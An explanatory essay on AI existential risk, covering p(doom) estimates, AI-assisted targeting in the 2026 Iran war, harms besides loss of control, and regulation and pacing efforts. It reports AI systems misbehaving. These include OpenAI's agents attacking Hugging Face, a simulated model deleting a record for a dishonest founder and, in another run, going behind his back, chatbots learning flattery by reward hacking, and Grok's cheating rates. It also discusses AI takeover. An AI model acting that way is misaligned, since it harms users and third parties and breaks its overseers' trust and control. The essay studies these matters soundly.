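### From 0.12% to 70%

Individuals' estimates vary more than these medians do. People in the field call such a number *p(doom)*. Interest in it rose, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, after a public warning from Anthropic in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that the researcher gave this estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)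 identifies him as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and collects two higher estimates. These are set beside Musk's figure from March 2024 and the sceptics of the 2023 forecasting exercise:

| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic (2023) | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe | 2100 |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI ending humanity | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within ten years |
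| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

The deadlines matter as much as the percentages. If the risk is the same every year, a 70% risk within three years is about 33% a year, while a 10% risk within ten years is about 1% a year. Hubinger and Williams might differ less if they were answering the same question, because Hubinger's figure presumably allows for some chance of regulation or a slowdown.

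Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, has recently warned about losing control of AI without giving a probability. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he was warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

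An AI takeover could happen without causing human extinction. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one in which most people died. Reporting the 22% as the chance of extinction would have been badly wrong.

Many of the people who give high estimates chose their careers because they were already worried about AI. Carlsmith says the same of himself and his friends. This selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. The wording and the date also differed, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Selection can also lower the estimates of people who build AI, since someone who thought it likely to kill everyone might not want to build it.

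### What the numbers can tell us

When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, we can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days with that forecast. We can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to do the checking.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a probability can rest on past cases, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. Human extinction from AI has no past cases and no well-tested theory, so estimates of its probability rest on judgement alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

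The form of the question can also change the answer enormously. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and 5% may be their way of writing "unlikely". AI researchers know more about AI, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at estimating small probabilities.

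A p(doom) of 10% is not a measurement, and the difference between 10% and 15% means nothing. The numbers are still useful for finding where people disagree. If two people put their own figures into Carlsmith's table and differ only on the fifth claim, they can discuss whether people could contain AI instead of arguing about whether it will be capable.

A rough estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. Ten percent of humanity is over 800 million people, so a 10% chance of losing more than that share by 2100 is an expected loss of at least 80 million lives. That is about a million a year, close to the number who die on the roads. With the 2% estimate for slow progress, the expected loss is about 200,000 a year. Governments spend heavily on dangers of that size, so even the median expert's lower figure would justify serious work on safety. Only a more reliable estimate could justify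 giving up AI's benefits altogether, because those benefits may include saving lives on the same scale.

This reasoning fails for very small probabilities. If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction were enough to justify any precaution, people could never do anything new. The case for precautions is therefore stronger if the chance is clearly more than negligible, as the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% arguably is.

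The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thinks a catastrophe this century is five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, partly because governments would have less time to respond.

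## Dangers other than loss of control, and whether talk of a threat hides them

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about catastrophe included deaths from misuse as well as deaths from AI that nobody controls. Some critics of the AI threat theory think the main danger is what people do with AI. Billy Stratton, a professor of English at the University of Denver, argues in an essay republished by NDTV that dread of AI distracts from the companies and tech moguls who stand to gain most from abusing it. If he is right, the harm is real but comes from people, and precautions against AI escaping control are the wrong ones.

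### What the early warners said about people

Hawking also saw a danger that comes from the people who own the machines and doesn't require any machine to disobey. A Reddit user asked him about unemployment caused by automation. In his October 2015 answer, which the World Economic Forum reprinted, he wrote that if machines produce everything, the outcome depends on who gets the wealth. Everyone could live in luxury, or most people could end up miserably poor "if the machine-owners successfully lobby against wealth redistribution". He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

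Three months earlier, he and Musk had signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). CSER is a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and both men advised it. The signatories meant weapons that select and attack targets without a person's involvement, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match a description, but not drones that a person aims. They feared an arms race that would soon put cheap autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators, and pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2015), the non-profit that published the letter, counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics.

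So the warners had made Stratton's point themselves, though it never became as famous as the demon or the end of the human race.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and worked out which unit was best placed to hit each target. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven. According to Akram-Boshar's *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (2026), the US government has also acknowledged using Grok, from Musk's own company.

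The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every minute and a half, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The admiral in charge credited AI with cutting some steps from hours or days to seconds. People still choose and review the targets, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon in the sense of the 2015 letter. The worry is that they may not be able to review targets properly at that speed.

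One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so public accounts of what went wrong rely heavily on unnamed sources.

Many critics immediately blamed AI for a deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a target list for years. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, including Iranian business listings. Software that compares old and new images might have caught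 the change, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that check.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a July account from CNN's sources, who said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform displayed alerts. If that is true, the software worked and people overrode it. Other reports that O'Connor cites, however, list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

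These accounts are more compatible than the argument over blame suggests. People made the mistake, and a faster campaign gave them less time to catch it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. The problem predates AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. More strikes also mean more mistakes. If one target in a thousand is a mistake, a campaign of 1,300 strikes would make one or two such mistakes, and a campaign of 13,000 would make about thirteen.

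How much AI contributed to the deaths in Minab will stay uncertain at least until the Pentagon publishes what it knows. On the evidence so far, the strike was an accident with a tool that people were using in a hurry, a kind of danger that the five claims of the AI threat theory don't cover. On that evidence, it was neither misuse, since no report suggests that anyone meant to hit a school, nor loss of control, since Maven did roughly what its makers built it to do.

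### A ban that hasn't come

The ban on autonomous weapons that Hawking and Musk asked for in 2015 still doesn't exist. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference chair said 128 states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The states have not agreed that the instrument will be binding.

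Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The forum decides by consensus, so one country can block any decision. Max Tegmark, Hawking's co-author in 2014, complained that states were settling for a fourteenth year of talk. Countries can avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as those that wanted to ban landmines did when they gave up on this same forum and signed their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

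ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. So the 2015 letter came early enough to be useful, and there may still be a little time to act on it.

### Young people's jobs

A 2016 article in The Conversation dismissed "fanciful killer AI robots" and predicted that the real dangers would be economic, because AI might do every job better than some people could. Ten years later, there is no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). The current dispute is about how AI affects people starting their careers.

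Hiring of young people can fall for many reasons, such as high interest rates, so economists compare jobs that AI can largely do with jobs it can't. If AI is responsible, the first group should do worse, as it does in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of people employed. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

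AI is therefore plausibly affecting beginners' jobs in some countries, but there is no general collapse in employment yet. None of this tests Hawking's warning, which was about who gets the gains. Employment could stay steady while owners took most of the new wealth. The share of income that goes to wages is a better measure, and in the United States it has barely changed.

### What they largely missed

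Hawking and Musk said little about criminals using AI. Musk told the governors in 2017 that an AI might start a war with fake news and spoofed emails, but he described the AI acting by itself. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacking was new, and that the thieves needed no AI for the rest. So AI gave the thieves one more way in, but it did not make the robbery possible on its own.

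They also didn't foresee that people would become attached to chatbots. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether chatbots caused it, because lonely people may be more likely to befriend one. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. If chatbots make people lonelier, the harm will be unusual because the user wants the product, the company is trying to help people or make money, and the machine does what it is asked.

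### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have made the best-known version of the charge that talk of a future AI threat distracts from present harms. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and Bender is a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote that paper. In March 2023 they and two colleagues argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from the actions of people and corporations. Alex Hanna and Bender repeated the argument in Scientific American that year, citing wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people assess risk in public, quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

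If talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, those who hear more of it should care less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

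Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups differed in what they read about but not in its tone. Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table gives the change in average ratings, compared with the control group, among people who had read about existential threats:

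| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the lower three rows should be negative. Only one of the six is, and the larger third study didn't replicate it. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they corrected for this, both figures in the top row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant, while the −0.42 narrowly missed significance. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

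This is good evidence against the simple form of the charge. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the claim of distraction as plainly untrue. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has had years of such headlines. A person can also worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a parliament has limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both superintelligence research and wrongful arrests. Gebru and Bender care a great deal about what regulators do. Testing whether talk of extinction diverts institutions' time and money would mean following laws, budgets and staff through the years after 2023, when that talk grew loud. Hoes herself was careful to tell the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the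 expense of present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have also failed to mobilise the public for long, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They also argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern, and support this with a test on 1,063 people. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have first-hand knowledge of the problem but also a strategy to defend. If they are right, people worried about extinction would help their own cause by talking about chatbots and jobs.

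### Is the warning an advertisement?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. The 2016 article in The Conversation suggested that such talk flatters the tech industry and attracts funding, and Heidy Khlaaf said much the same of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. This criticism can't apply to Hawking, who had no AI to sell, but Musk is easier to suspect because he now sells it.

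Several kinds of evidence would support it:

- internal documents in which a company rates its models as much weaker or safer than it tells the public
- outside tests that keep finding less ability than the company announced
- customers or investors who pay more after a warning
- companies that warn of extinction while fighting any rule that would cost them money

On the first point, the little evidence outsiders have points the other way. When Anthropic reported in August how much AI had sped up its research, the private version was slightly more dramatic than the public one. The employees who spoke to Axios also sounded more alarmed than their companies did in their statements. On the second point, METR's estimate for Anthropic was slightly higher than the company's public figure. An experiment could settle the third point by offering business buyers the same product with and without a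 frightening statement from its maker.

OpenAI also presumably lost sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A critic could reply that withholding a model is the best advertisement, but if releasing and withholding a model both count as marketing, no evidence could count against the charge of marketing. Barnett and colleagues found the same fault in theories of doom.

Not everyone in the industry talks this way. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, dismisses AI "doomerism" as a Silicon Valley fantasy (Bolt, 2026, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*). His company sells Maven and has military customers, so it may well prefer a reputation for reliability. Warning about AI and dismissing the warnings can both help a company sell its products, so a commercial motive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't show whether it is true.

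### Which dangers share a remedy

Misuse and loss of control overlap most in hacking. A thief can use an AI that is good at finding security flaws, and OpenAI's agents used the same ability without anyone directing them. Repairing flaws faster, limiting who can use the strongest hacking models and watching what agents do all guard against both dangers, so money spent on them is rarely wasted, whichever danger proves greater.

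Weapons are a similar case. RAND's researchers thought an AI trying to cause human extinction would need control of weapons or factories. A rule that keeps a person in charge of every weapon would make that harder, and it would also restrain generals and dictators. The rule would have to guarantee that person enough time to think. In Iran, people were formally in charge, but they were under pressure to act "faster than the enemy can react", as the American commander put it. Musk described the same pressure to the governors when he said that no company could slow down alone.

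The harm chatbots do to users shares a cause with loss of control, but the two problems mostly need different remedies. A model trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter them instead of helping them, which is reward hacking where a person, rather than a program, gives the score. Better training would help with both problems. Age limits and rules on how companies market companion chatbots would protect lonely teenagers, but they wouldn't stop an agent from breaking out of a test.

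Jobs and inequality compete more directly with loss of control for lawmakers' time, because they need measures separate from those that make AI safe. Taxing AI profits and sharing the money would address Hawking's worry about machine-owners and slow the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But it wouldn't make any AI safer, and it might make a government that depends on the revenue less willing to halt a dangerous system.

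Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. An AI that does whatever its user tells it is the easiest to control, but also the most useful to a criminal or a tyrant. An AI that refuses bad orders is safer against misuse, but someone has to decide which orders are bad, and a model that decides for itself is harder to control. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.5 obeyed a dishonest founder in one run by deleting a record, and went behind his back in another. A developer who had read only about misuse would want to train away the first behaviour, and one who had read only about loss of control would want to train away the second.

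## What the warners asked for and what they did

Developers choose how obedient to make an AI, and Hawking and Musk didn't want to leave such choices to developers alone. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors complained that almost nobody was doing serious research on the risks. Musk wanted public oversight in place before a disaster. In March 2023, five years after Hawking's death, Musk also joined a call for the labs to pause.

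### Safety research

The request for research has been the most successful of these. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, and he and Hawking signed an open letter asking researchers to make AI beneficial as well as capable. METR, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which produced much of the evidence about today's models, didn't exist in 2014. The leading labs also have their own safety teams.

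Safety research hasn't kept up with the models, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks all the labs spend far too little on safety even for their own good, because customers would buy more from a lab they could trust.

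### Insight before rules

In the 2014 answer in which he compared AI to a demon, Musk said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He called for regulation again when he spoke to US governors in July 2017. About a week later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in a live video and argued that AI would prevent car crashes and help doctors diagnose disease. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

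The exchange made Musk sound like an opponent of AI, and in August he tried to correct that on a call with Tesla's investors. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) prints his remarks in full. He wanted governments to first have "insight" into what companies were doing, and only then decide what rules the public needed. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

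Zuckerberg's reply would have been a good objection to a ban, but Musk asked for an agency to study AI, which doesn't prevent anyone from building safer cars. Zuckerberg hasn't changed his mind much. Semafor reports that in July 2026 he was surprised that discussion of AI was "so filled with doom" and argued that a few institutions shouldn't keep superintelligence to themselves. That same week his chief scientist at Meta, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement warning that AI might develop faster than people can control it.

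### Laws and promises

Governments now have some of the insight Musk wanted, and laws in a few places require companies to provide it. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state and publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws too. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control.

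The US government has no comparable law, but it can stop a release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and how officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted under few published rules. Such powers are binding, but companies can't know in advance what will trigger them, and the public can't tell whether officials are using them for safety or trade policy.

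Otherwise the US government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily show the government their unreleased models. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

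The accord had no dates until 3 December. Each company now has until the end of the month to set up a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company that misses the date faces no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews come in January. So the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

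Congress could turn these promises into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Musk asked the governors for, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None had passed by early December.

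Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed either, would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It follows an October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with over 50,000 signatures, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. AI Safety Newsletter gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: a broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. Reason magazine objects that the bill's definitions would make some of today's AI illegal, which lends some support to Zuckerberg's complaint about safer cars.

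| Measure | Status in December 2026 | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU rules for the most capable models | In force | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies | No penalty |
| Bills in Congress, including the ban | Not passed | Nothing |

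A fine of $1 million is small for companies that spend billions on computing. California's law works mainly by making companies put their safety plans in writing, so anyone can see when a company breaks its plan.

### Why nobody paused

The March 2023 letter, also from the Future of Life Institute, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the labs refused. The labs did not pause, and governments did not step in. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that today's systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4.

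Musk had told the governors in 2017 that no company could slow down alone. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the labs in the same position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by letting the other down, though both would do better by cooperating. With invented numbers, one of two competing labs might face these payoffs:

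| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

Each lab gets 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

A penalty for racing changes the result if the penalty times the chance of being caught is more than 1. If inspectors would catch half of all secret training runs, the penalty has to be more than 2. If they would catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10, and if they would never catch any, no penalty is large enough. A slowdown therefore needs some way to check what other labs are doing, and in 2023 nobody had one.

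"Pacing the Frontier", the statement Zhao signed, asks for that. It came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The 1,224 employees who had signed by the next day asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz quotes a first-evening count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its lab DeepMind (1.9%). He called SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, conspicuously missing, though Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists xAI among the signatories' employers.

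Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the statement was too soft. If experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees with Soares about the danger but thinks the mild wording was needed to get so many senior people to sign. The bridge comparison also leaves out the hard part, which is that no single government can close every AI lab the way one authority can close a bridge.

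The lead sponsors of the binding laws in New York, Illinois and California don't think laws will be enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) say they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, and they call on the labs to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders can verify.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the July statement and wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" of improvement (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). His first step was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would too. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the alarm and two days later called it a "sick conspiracy".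 He signed the accord with the same companies before the end of the month, but its headline commitments are about controls and audits, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### Musk's own companies

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit with Altman and others in December 2015. He left its board in 2018, and a year later it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the mission he had funded. He lost the case in May 2026. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls it "a losing battle in court".

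His other AI company, xAI, is harder to reconcile with the pause letter. He announced it in July 2023, but he had registered it in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out. So he already owned a new AI company when he asked the leading labs to pause for six months. He didn't break the letter's terms, because they covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, Grok, scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. But a pause on those terms would have held back xAI's competitors while xAI caught up.

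xAI still hasn't caught up. In August 2026 SpaceX finished buying Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, describes a reported staff meeting at which Musk said that xAI had fallen behind. Around the same time he was arguing that his company had to build powerful AI before others did, for a reason that Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, couldn't make sense of.

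Grok has a poor safety record. In July 2025, xAI had to delete posts in which Grok praised Hitler. At the end of that year, users found that Grok would edit photographs to undress almost anyone, including children. Masnick and Bode recount that Musk at first joined in by having Grok put his face on a man in a bikini, and later said that people who used it to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users for making images of child sexual abuse with Grok, and victims are suing xAI. Grok 4.7 also had one of the highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests.

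Most of this is misuse or careless design and has nothing to do with superintelligence, but it shows how Musk's company handles a foreseeable danger when precautions are fairly easy. Other image generators already refused such requests. Musk had spent years asking regulators to act before AI did harm, yet he let his own product do harm.

### "Let's enjoy the ride"

In an interview published on 23 July 2026, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said the most likely result was "an age of amazing abundance" in which anyone could have anything they thought of. Asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said, "I think it is unlikely," and added that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people.

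Minton Beddoes pointed out that Musk used to sound worried. According to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, he replied that the risk is "not zero" but that he has decided to look on the bright side or, as he put it later, to "enjoy the ride". He said he could see no way to stop AI, and that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought abundance was the most likely outcome.

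She then asked if he still gave a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots ending humanity. According to the summary published with the transcript, he confirmed the figure, but he answered that in the long run we are all dead, and then talked about the heat death of the universe. She tried again, asking if he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said.

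Musk gave two different reasons for carrying on. One is that nobody can stop AI, which may be true and would make the button irrelevant. The other is that stopping would be a mistake even if it were possible, because things will probably turn out well. That is a bad argument given his own earlier figures. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will probably turn out well too, but the chance of death is about 17%. Pausing AI would only delay the abundance, so to justify not pressing the button, he would have to show that the benefits are worth such a risk and that waiting a few years to reduce it would do too much harm.

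He did have a proposal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested that the US government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models, and Musk wanted to build on that:

- The leading labs hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.
- Each lab gives its rivals a week or two with a new model before release.
- Chinese labs take part, and reviewers flag dangers to both Washington and Beijing.
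- A government steps in only if a lab doesn't deal with a problem that others have flagged.

Musk wanted peer review by rival labs to start "immediately". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted to keep officials in the background because someone without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a model is safe to release.

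Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models. But they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, since delaying one lab helps the rest, or to go easy on each other so that everyone can release on time. An independent regulator would have neither problem. A week or two is also very short, given that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on one question about the speed of research. And a review before release would miss models that labs keep for internal use, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

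The plan would still be better than nothing, and it includes China, which most American proposals leave for later. But it is much weaker than what Musk wanted in 2017, when he asked governments to study AI first and then set rules. xAI could also have started cooperating much earlier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and xAI isn't a member.

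### September to December 2026

Musk recorded the interview on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so news of the attack might have changed his mind. On 22 July he replied to a summary of the attack and other AI news with "We are in the Singularity". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) argues that Musk gave up nothing by saying those three words, and that he didn't defend them when Trump called the idea a conspiracy two days later. Grech wrote this on 17 September, before SpaceX signed the accord. But the accord doesn't slow anything down, so signing it didn't show whether Musk would accept a slower pace.

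Musk's later remarks resemble those he made in July. At a conference in Los Angeles in September, he answered a question about the danger by joking that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that there was some chance of AI threatening humanity's existence but that he could do nothing to stop it. According to Lenta.ru, he explained that he could either watch or take part, that taking part was more interesting, and that he hoped to steer AI in a safer direction. The Chinese portal Sina reports that on 1 December he told Tablet magazine the chance of AI destroying humanity was not zero. RIA Novosti adds that he named AI alongside natural disasters and nuclear war.

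Musk therefore still believes that AI could end humanity, but he has mostly stopped demanding that someone prevent it. Backing Amodei doesn't strictly contradict this, since he can welcome a slowdown while doubting that it will happen. Still, he owns a leading AI company and could do more to bring about a slowdown than agree with it.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which he said had "more or less a monopoly on AI" at the time. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader. He admitted that this had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention".

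The reasoning behind OpenAI goes back to an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, which became public through the lawsuit. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In steps, the argument is:

1. AI could be extremely dangerous.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. It would be safer if careful people built it first.
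4. So careful people should start a lab.

The argument leaves out how other labs will respond. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to release a rival. A new lab may be more careful than the existing ones and still make everyone less safe if it makes the others hurry.

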